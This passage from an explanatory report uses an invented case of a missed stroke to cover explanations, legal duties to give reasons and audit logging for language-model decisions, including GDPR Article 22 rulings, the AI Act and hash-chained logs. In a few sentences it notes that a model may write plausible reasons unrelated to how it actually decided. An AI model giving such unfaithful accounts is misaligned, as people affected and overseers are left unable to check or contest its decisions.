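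*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* tested a more elaborate version called VERDICT on clinical trials. Language models translate each trial's criteria into logical conditions and mark each fact about the patient as observed, assumed under a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a conventional program for logical problems, then derives the decision and the smallest set of changes that would reverse it.

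On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT scored 0.828 on a measure that combines missed and false matches, where 1 is perfect. The best system that left the decision to a language model scored 0.776 with the same underlying model, GPT-5-mini. Making the decision explainable therefore did not reduce accuracy here. Using a solver is not enough by itself, since another system that used one scored only 0.700.

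The researchers traced the cause of each of the 59 disagreements between VERDICT and the reference answers. In 31, the record lacked some information, and VERDICT's assumption about it differed from the one behind the reference answer. In another 14, the reference answer used a looser standard for a match. Only 10 came from misreading the text, and none from faulty logic. Nobody could have sorted the errors this way for a language model that only answers "ineligible".

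The solver also applies the policies for missing information the same way every time. Language models that made the decision themselves did not follow those policies in about 19% to 29% of cases, even when the researchers had already applied the policy to each condition.

These results come from invented patient records. A single clinician judged the explanations and preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 comparisons with one rival and 11 of 16 with another.

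Keeping the rule outside the model also has practical advantages. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a tool that checks medical records against guidelines, and notes that a hospital can adopt an updated guideline immediately and verify each checklist item separately. The hospital does not have to retrain the model or guess whether it has learned the change.

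The design suits only decisions that people can write down as rules. Young similarly says that an earlier method, which translates questions into program code, doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. Some of an experienced dispatcher's judgement may be impossible to write as a list of conditions. A system that relies on a list will miss whatever the list omits, as Noora Health's did with the overdue pregnancy.

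The extraction step is also as opaque as before. Misreadings affected 10 of the 363 decisions, or 2.8%, which is more than the 2% of emergencies that the invented service misses. A dispatcher can catch such an error by comparing the table with the message, and the service can count how often the model misreads each condition. The family can learn that the model found no sign of a weak hand, and that the rule required one. Explaining why the model did not recognise a weak hand in "keeps dropping his cup" still requires the methods above, with all their limits.

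## What the law requires to be explained to the person affected

If the father survives his stroke, he may want to know why no ambulance came. In the EU, he can turn first to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here, the controller is the emergency service. The GDPR protects only living people, so if the father died, his family would have to rely on other laws.

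### When the GDPR prohibits automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly significantly. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition, so controllers must obey it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
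- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In all three cases, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Unlike human review, this intervention comes after the decision.

A decision can count as solely automated even if a person takes part. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the result. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

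The emergency service could hardly justify automatic dispatch without a special law. It has no contract with the people who write to it, and a man having a stroke cannot realistically give explicit consent. His message also contains health data, and Article 22 allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR lets organisations use personal data to protect someone's vital interests, but Article 22 has no such exception for automated decisions.

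### SCHUFA: a score that counts as a decision

The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving a negative report on her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

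The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but one of its recitals says the term may include "a measure", and the CJEU considered it broad enough to cover a calculated score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that the score was itself a decision under Article 22 because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

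The CJEU also pointed out that if the score did not count as a decision, the person refused would get no explanation of it. SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. The judgment therefore sets no percentage above which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and national courts will have to examine how scores are used in practice in other cases.

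### Is a model's label a decision?

When software dispatches on the label, the decision clearly falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment matters more when a dispatcher has the final say. A company that sells urgency labels to several ambulance services, and decides for itself how to produce them, is in much the same position as the credit agency in that case if dispatchers nearly always follow the labels. It may then have to explain the labels itself. It is less certain that the judgment applies when one organisation both produces the label and acts on it, because the CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection between two organisations. Even so, the dispatchers' involvement would have to be real for the decision to fall outside Article 22.

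The share of labels that dispatchers accept is weak evidence that they review the messages. A dispatcher who read all 902 "non-urgent" messages in a day and made no mistakes would change two labels and accept 99.8% of them, while one who read nothing would accept 100%. To tell them apart, a court would need to know how long dispatchers spend on each message, what they see, and how many planted errors they catch.

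### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, people can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). Controllers must also provide this information without being asked when they collect the data. The CJEU interpreted the quoted phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019. It gave her no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough.

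The information the agency gave CK did not fit the facts. The agency had told her that certain data about her had "equal weighting", and its information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had refused her as not creditworthy.

A court-appointed expert thought that CK should at least receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

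The CJEU instead requires the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

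The CJEU based this on the purpose of the explanation. People cannot properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

A controller that considers some of the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that this rule is incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

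An emergency service can give this kind of explanation without the model's weights, but it may have to disclose its prompt and the threshold for sending an ambulance. It might want to keep these secret so that callers don't learn which words get an ambulance faster. Under the judgment, the authority or the court would decide whether this serious concern outweighs the father's interest.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

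The GDPR's right to an explanation largely stops applying when a person actually makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of this gap. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

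That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a dispatcher saw the "non-urgent" label and sent nobody, the emergency service would have to explain how the dispatcher used the label and which facts led to the decision. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

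People can only ask for an explanation if they know that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) therefore requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the 2026 changes to the Act set fixed starting dates for this duty.

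Article 86 may already apply, because it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems and, according to the European Parliament, most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for Annex III systems start only on 2 December 2027, so it probably has no practical effect before then. Even afterwards, deployers of older systems could argue that they owe no explanation until the system's design changes significantly.

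### The duty of public authorities to give reasons

Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before anyone used AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on EU institutions, and national laws impose similar ones. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for its decision. Where the authority has discretion, it should also show which considerations guided its choice. The act exempts some decisions produced in large numbers or by automatic equipment, if the circumstances don't call for reasons.

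Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, thinks that under certain circumstances authorities can meet their duty to give reasons with text written by a language model, but stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. She also points out that nobody can trace a model's output to parts of its input with certainty.

How much this matters depends on the type of decision. Suppose a benefit is available only to people who earn less than €1,500 a month, and a claimant earns €1,700. A refusal that cites the limit and the claimant's income is correct, whatever happened inside the model that drafted it. Both the claimant and a court can check the two numbers.

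When a decision is discretionary, such as whether to waive a repayment because of hardship, the claimant needs to know what the authority considered and how much weight it gave to each point. An official who weighs the case and uses a model only to draft the letter can check that the draft gives the real reasons. But if the model makes the decision and then writes the reasons, they may be plausible but unrelated to the decision. German law avoids the most serious cases of this problem by allowing fully automated administrative decisions only where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement.

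Officials also invent reasons after the fact, but courts try to limit this. In *Ermakov* (1996), an English court overturned a housing decision after the council tried to defend it with reasons that differed from those in its letter. An official can also be questioned about what happened, whereas asking the model again would only produce more text.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

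The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has a strict rule for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

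The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. For a points-based system, the commentary accepts a simple method, which is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. These numbers are invented:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
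|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Repayment history | 40 | 42 | 2 |

If an applicant lost the most points on a scorecard for income and time in the job, the lender would give those as the principal reasons for refusal. A language model that reads the whole application and answers "refuse" doesn't assign points to each factor. The lender could change details in the application and see whether the answer changes, but might still miss a principal reason. Relying on reasons the model wrote would be even riskier.

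In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders could not use algorithms too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The bureau withdrew many of its guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. A November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with discrimination and special credit programmes and would not change the requirement to state reasons.

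### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The government can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The main change is that organisations can generally make significant automated decisions without needing one of the three exceptions. In return, they must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A bank could therefore refuse loans automatically if it provided these safeguards.

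The old approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. Decisions based on such data need either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract. The emergency service would therefore have nearly the same difficulty in London as in Vienna. UK courts can take SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria into account but don't have to follow either.

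### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, which is separate from the law that delayed the AI Act. The proposed Article 22 listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, a change that would benefit lenders most. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) argued that the new necessity test would weaken an important safeguard.

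The member states seem to have been sceptical too. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a recital in a later draft still restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position's main GDPR changes without mentioning Article 22, but it may leave out a smaller amendment. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's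 *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it remain in force.

### Which duties a language model's operator can meet

Without knowing how the model works inside, the emergency service could tell the father that a language model labelled the message "non-urgent", that the model used only the text of the message, that nobody read the message, and which rule then led the software to send no ambulance. It could also run the message again with "his right hand is weak" in place of the dropped cup and report whether the label changed. The service can verify each of these statements if it has kept the right records.

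If the software sampled the label at random, the explanation would also have to include that fact, which services would be reluctant to put in a letter.

The service should not present a reason the model wrote, such as "no injury mentioned", as the principle actually applied. CK received an explanation like this, which sounded reasonable but did not fit the decision.

| Duty | What the person must be told | Does it require a faithful account of the model's reasoning? |
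|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Procedure and principles actually applied, and the data used | Probably not, if tested counterfactuals are enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Mostly not |
| Duty to give reasons | Factual and legal grounds | Not for fixed rules, but yes if the model exercises discretion |
| US credit law | The principal reasons actually relied on | Yes, at least for the main factors |
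| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision | Probably not |

The first row is the least certain. The CJEU suggested counterfactuals for a credit profile built from structured data, where the possible differences are easy to list. A free-text message can vary in countless ways, and a court might not accept two or three counterfactual tests as an account of the "principles". Complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining a decision, so one that can't provide anything better may have to choose a simpler system. The safest design for all five duties is to use the model only to extract facts and have a published rule determine the decision, provided that the person also sees what the model extracted.

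### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people lack the time and expertise to use one, and an individual explanation may not reveal that a system treats a whole group unfairly. They preferred measures that don't depend on individuals, such as impact assessments and certification.

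The court cases support them. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK, whose case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, won in Austria in October 2019 but needed another judgment in February 2025 to establish what she was entitled to. Few people would persist for that long. Many people harmed by automated decisions never challenge them because they don't know that a system made a mistake.

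Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell offered a partial reply in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), arguing that a counterfactual can be useful without any description of the algorithm. A claimant who learns that an income of €1,400 would have qualified can use a payslip to check whether the agency recorded the right income, without any technical knowledge.

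A single challenge can also help people who never complained, as the court case over Robodebt did. If the first debt notices had explained the income averaging clearly, recipients and their lawyers might have found the error much sooner. This reply is convincing for debts, benefits and credit, where someone can still correct the decision. Edwards and Veale's other measures are still needed to look for errors that nobody contests.

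Explanations help people much less when they need an ambulance. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to answer a request, but the father had four and a half hours. An immediate reply that no ambulance was coming, with a dispatcher's phone number, would have given his family a real chance to contest the decision.

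## The records needed to reconstruct and audit a decision

An emergency service can tell a father what happened to the message he sent only if its software stored the details at the time. An auditor would need to know more than the father, including what went into the model, which model processed it and with what settings, what came out, and what the software did with the output. The auditor would also need to know who could have stopped the software from acting and whether similar messages got the same label.

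### What to store for each decision

The service has to store both the message the caller sent and the full prompt the model received, because a difference between them may be the only sign that the software cut the message short. If the software retrieves documents, such as a stroke guideline, the service also has to store the exact version of each, because someone may edit the document later.

The record needs the exact model version, because providers release several versions under one name. It also needs version numbers for the parser and the dispatch rule, since the service's own programs change. It should include the model's raw output as well as the parsed label. If the model wrote "This sounds serious" and the parser fell back on "non-urgent", a log with only the label would make a parsing fault look like a medical misjudgement.

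This is an invented record for the father's message:

| Field | Entry | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Message received | Full text, 22:41:07 | Words lost or delayed before the model received them |
| Full prompt | Instruction version 14 and the full text | Shortened message or wrong instruction |
| Retrieved documents | None | Outdated or irrelevant guideline |
| Model | Name, dated version, provider's server code | Unannounced update |
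| Service's software | Dispatch program 3.2 | Faulty release |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no seed | Label chosen at random |
| Raw output | "non-urgent" (probabilities: urgent 60%, non-urgent 40%) | Misjudgement by the model, or a near tie |
| Parsed label | Non-urgent | Parser error or unsafe fallback |
| Checks | Format valid, chest-pain rule not triggered, no probability threshold set | Missing or disabled check |
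| Reviewer | None assigned | Missing review |
| Action | No ambulance, case closed 22:41:09 | Wrong rule or failed command |
| Outcome, added later | Admitted next day with a stroke | The missed emergency itself |

Most of these entries look normal, but the temperature does not. Suppose the approved configuration specified zero, and a technician raised it to 1 for a test and forgot to change it back. The model gave "urgent" the higher probability, but the random draw picked the other label. At the approved setting, the output would have been "urgent" and an ambulance would have gone. If the log had left out the temperature and the probabilities, investigators would probably have blamed the model's medical judgement and started rewriting the prompt.

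Software often logs only the actions it takes, so a decision not to send an ambulance may go unrecorded. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. Under that definition, not sending an ambulance can be an event to log.

### Recording what the reviewer did

If a dispatcher had reviewed the label, the record would need details of the oversight as well as the dispatcher's name and a tick. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls for evidence of who the reviewer was, what they could decide, what should have made them intervene, whom they could turn to, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It points out that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. The times at which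 the reviewer opened and closed each message are also useful, because they would reveal a reviewer who confirmed 40 labels in 40 seconds without reading the messages.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough when people and AI work together. Its proposed log also records when authority passed between them, how they repaired misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. The most useful addition is probably a comparison between the system's declared role and the role it played in practice. If the manual describes a label as advisory but dispatchers accept it without opening the message, the log should show both.

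The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The passenger had kept a screenshot, and a tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024. Two examples are too few to show that auditors would find more faults with the longer log, but the extra fields take up little storage.

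### Why a replay may not match the record

Rerunning the model once to check this record could easily mislead an investigator. At temperature 1 with no seed, each run has a 60% chance of producing "urgent" instead of the logged output, so a single run will probably contradict the log even if the log is accurate. A hundred runs would be more useful. If between 50 and 70 of them give "urgent", the recorded probabilities are probably right.

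With sampling off, the main obstacle is rounding, which varies with the server's load. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the 0.1 disappears when it is added to a number with 21 digits before the decimal point.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model can give different outputs for the same input because the server processes inputs in batches of varying size. A common explanation is that a processor's many parts finish in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave identical results every time. The results changed when the same row of numbers was part of a larger batch. An investigator who replays a message alone on a quiet server might therefore get the same label ten times,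 even though the busy server produced a different one when the decision was made.

In September 2025 the company reported an experiment with Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The company sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

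Both versions are correct, so auditors should compare decisions instead of exact wording. The long identical opening is also encouraging for a service that needs only a one-word label, but a model that writes out its reasoning first has many more chances to diverge before it gets there. The experiment used only one prompt, so it can't show how often borderline emergency messages would change.

Thinking Machines Lab made the arithmetic independent of the batch by rewriting matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales the model's internal numbers. All 1,000 texts were then identical.

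To measure the slowdown, the company had a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one graphics processor. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The emergency service needs only 1,000 one-word answers a day, so it would hardly notice the delay. But it would have to run the model itself or find a provider that offers repeatable arithmetic. The method guarantees the same output only on the same type of processor with the same software versions, so the record needs to include the processor type and the software versions.

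### Updated and retired models

Replay can also fail because the provider has changed the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. If a log recorded the model only as "GPT-4", an auditor could not tell which version had made a decision.

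Providers also retire models. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it was withdrawing its Codex models, although it later kept access open for researchers. An organisation that runs a model with public weights can keep its own copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and one with 235 billion takes up 470 gigabytes. Most public services can afford that much storage.

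When a replay differs from the record, the recorded probabilities help to narrow down the cause. Rounding mainly affects borderline cases. If the log shows 99.9% for "non-urgent" and a replay with sampling off produces "urgent", rounding is a very unlikely cause, and somebody has probably changed the model, the prompt or the record.

### How hash chains reveal tampering

An organisation that faces a lawsuit has a motive to alter its log. A hash chain makes this harder. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one letter gives a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. For each new record, the software calculates the code from the record joined to the previous code:

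hᵢ = H(recordᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

H is the hash function, hᵢ is the code for record i, and ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of text.

If a manager changes "none assigned" to "dispatcher 12" in record 5,000, the record no longer matches its code. If the manager also replaces that code, the code for record 5,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

However, a manager with full access could recalculate every later code. The service produces 365,000 records a year, and an ordinary computer could recalculate the codes for all of them in seconds. The service therefore has to send its latest code regularly to somebody outside its control, such as a regulator. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking digital time stamps in this way in 1991, later co-founded a company that printed a code in the *New York Times* every week. Even if the service sent a code every day,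 the manager could still rewrite the records made since the last code was sent.

A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the program logged "ambulance sent" and the command then failed, the chain would preserve the false entry. It also can't reveal messages that were never logged. To find those, an auditor has to compare the log with an independent count, for example from the telephone network. If the network delivered 1,000 messages and the log has 998 records, two are missing.

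### Logging and retention under the AI Act

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's official page, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its daily operation. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

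Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results. A provider of an emergency dispatch system could therefore log only times and error codes, though it would struggle to argue that such a log is adequate for a system that decides who gets an ambulance.

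The draft European standard defines traceability rather narrowly. According to CEN, the logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Such logs would expose the technician's mistake, because temperature 1 departed from the approved configuration. If the provider had approved temperature 1, the log could show the system working as approved even though the father would still have received no ambulance.

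The Act sets different retention periods for logs and documents. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An auditor who arrived after three years could therefore find documentation showing that the approved temperature was zero, but no log of the temperature actually used.

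Six months is short compared with the time people need to contest a decision. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA took more than five years to reach a judgment, and many people in Michigan learned of their fraud findings only when they found money missing. CEN's draft would help where harm is irreversible, because it requires providers to plan for logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The emergency service should probably keep its logs for years, since a stroke can cause permanent damage and the family may not at first connect it with the message.

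Some useful records are outside the service's control. A company that hosts the model knows how busy its server was, but it may not store or share this information. Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor, also warns that a system often outlives the contract with the software supplier that keeps its logs. The service should therefore have its own copy of these records.

Article 26 also requires deployers that identify a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty is of little help until the hospital tells the service about the father.

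For the emergency service, the logging duty starts with the other Annex III duties on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

### Logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the details: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1, which builds on it for the AI Act. Under CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international draft, a log entry typically contains a time, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity rating. The order of entries should match the order of events where technically feasible. Developers must document what happens if the log runs out of memory. If the emergency service's software kept dispatching after it stopped logging, decisions made during its busiest hour could go unrecorded.

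VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, sorts the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Much of the information it lists concerns errors, including error codes, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The father's message caused no software error, so a log that started only after an error would not include it. The draft also lists a user's request and its outcome as triggers, and a service whose worst failures look normal should use both triggers for every message.

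Neither standard was final in June 2026, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final-draft stage. DIN still lists the German edition as a project. Public comment on the European standard began on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin.

After a standard is published, the European Commission must assess it and then cite it in the EU's Official Journal before providers who follow it are legally presumed to meet the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The quality-management standard was the first to get this far, according to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a December update from the law firm Arthur Cox.

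A company that trains its own model can also trace a decision back to how the model was trained. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that produces a model. With these, engineers could identify the training data used for the version that mislabelled the father's message. A customer of a hosted model normally can't trace a decision back this far.

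### Conventions for model and tool calls

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, already provides a common format for part of the record. It divides the handling of a request into timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed and the number of tokens. Recording both models is useful because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a particular version.

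When a model uses a tool, such as a search for a patient's record, the call gets its own span. The spans share an identifier, so an investigator can follow a case through several programs. This matters most for systems that take many steps, because a harmful mistake may come long before the final output.

The conventions were still under development in 2025, and names can change between editions. They also recommend against recording prompts and outputs by default, because these can be large and contain personal data. An emergency service that installed such a tool with its default settings could therefore record how long the model took but not what the father's family wrote.

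### Auditing many cases at once

It takes many records to show whether the system treats some people worse than others. Suppose people writing in a second language report 10% of the emergencies, and the model misses 5% of theirs but only about 1.7% of everyone else's. The overall miss rate is still 2%. In a month, the service would miss about 15 of their 300 emergencies. At the overall rate it would miss six, and chance alone would rarely raise that above 11.

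A month of records would therefore be enough to detect the difference, but only if the service learned about every miss. If it learned of one in five, it would know of three misses when it expected about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The log contains the model's labels, but the true urgency has to come from hospitals, callbacks or clinicians who read a random sample. The auditor also needs to know which language each person normally uses, and that isn't always obvious from a short message.

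Logged messages are useful for changed-input tests too, because they have the mix of topics and spelling found in real callers' messages. An auditor could run 1,000 of them with and without the added remark "my doctor thinks it's nothing". The remark might change 30 labels from "urgent" to "non-urgent" and 10 the other way. If it had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about once in 450 tests. The auditor should also run the unaltered messages twice to see how many labels change without any edit.

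The most urgent use of the log is to find other people harmed by the same fault. Once investigators discover the wrong temperature in the father's record, they can search for every message where "urgent" had a probability above 50% but the final label was "non-urgent". No message should match when sampling is off. Staff can call the people who sent the matching messages before anyone has worked out why the technician forgot to restore the setting. The versions and times in the log show when the fault began, so the search does not have to cover the whole year.

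### Privacy, storage and secrecy

A complete log is also a large collection of health data. The emergency service would store 365,000 messages a year, many of them describing symptoms, along with telephone numbers. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, so the chance that it might be useful later is a poor reason to keep it indefinitely. According to VDE, the international draft allows outsiders access only if they have permission, can keep the data secure and can delete it when they no longer need it.

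Removing names and telephone numbers reduces the risk but makes auditing harder, because the service needs an identifier to match a message with a hospital admission. One solution is to replace each telephone number with a code and let only a few people see which code belongs to whom.

Deletion can also conflict with tamper protection, since removing a record breaks the hash chain. The service can avoid this by keeping the message in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain. It should add a long random number to each message before hashing, because somebody could otherwise guess a short message and check the guess against its hash. After the service deletes the message and the random number, the chain stays intact, but nobody can use it to recover the text.

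Records of short messages take little storage. At 10 kilobytes per record, the service would need about 3.7 gigabytes a year. A system that read five megabytes of documents for each of 1,000 cases a day would need about 1.8 terabytes a year, though it could save space by storing each document version only once. Recording a probability for every possible token would waste space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per number, that takes 400 kilobytes for each token of output, and the emergency service needs only the probabilities for its two labels. CEN warns that logging can also slow a system down, which matters more for equipment that must react within milliseconds.

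Provider secrecy is harder to deal with. Some providers offer dated model versions, but customers usually cannot verify what runs on the server. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the full text. Customers can log only what the provider returns, so the contract should require notice of updates, a fixed version for as long as possible, and access to stored records after an incident.

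The service can also check for silent updates itself by sending the same 200 old messages to the model every night and comparing the probabilities with those from previous nights. Rounding should cause only small changes, so a sudden shift in the probabilities for many messages would point to an update. This check could detect an update in one night, compared with about a month by counting "urgent" labels. It would miss an update that affected only unusual messages, so the 200 should include different languages, spellings and symptoms.

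### Questions that a complete log leaves open

Even a record with every field filled in would not explain why the model assigned a 40% probability to "non-urgent" for the father. The stored reasoning may be incomplete, so investigators would still have to run altered versions of the message through the same model while they have access to it.

The log also can't show what a reviewer was thinking. A dispatcher who had the message open for 30 seconds may have read it carefully or been talking to a colleague, so the service still needs to test reviewers with planted errors.

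The record also isn't enough to determine who was responsible. The technician left the temperature at 1, but somebody else approved a system in which one wrong setting could stop an ambulance. The log covers only what the service did, so a doctor would have to judge whether earlier treatment would have prevented the father's injuries.

The outcome is the easiest field to get wrong. If a caller dies at home and nobody connects the death with the message, the outcome field stays empty. An auditor who takes an empty field to mean that nothing went wrong will count the "non-urgent" classification as correct.
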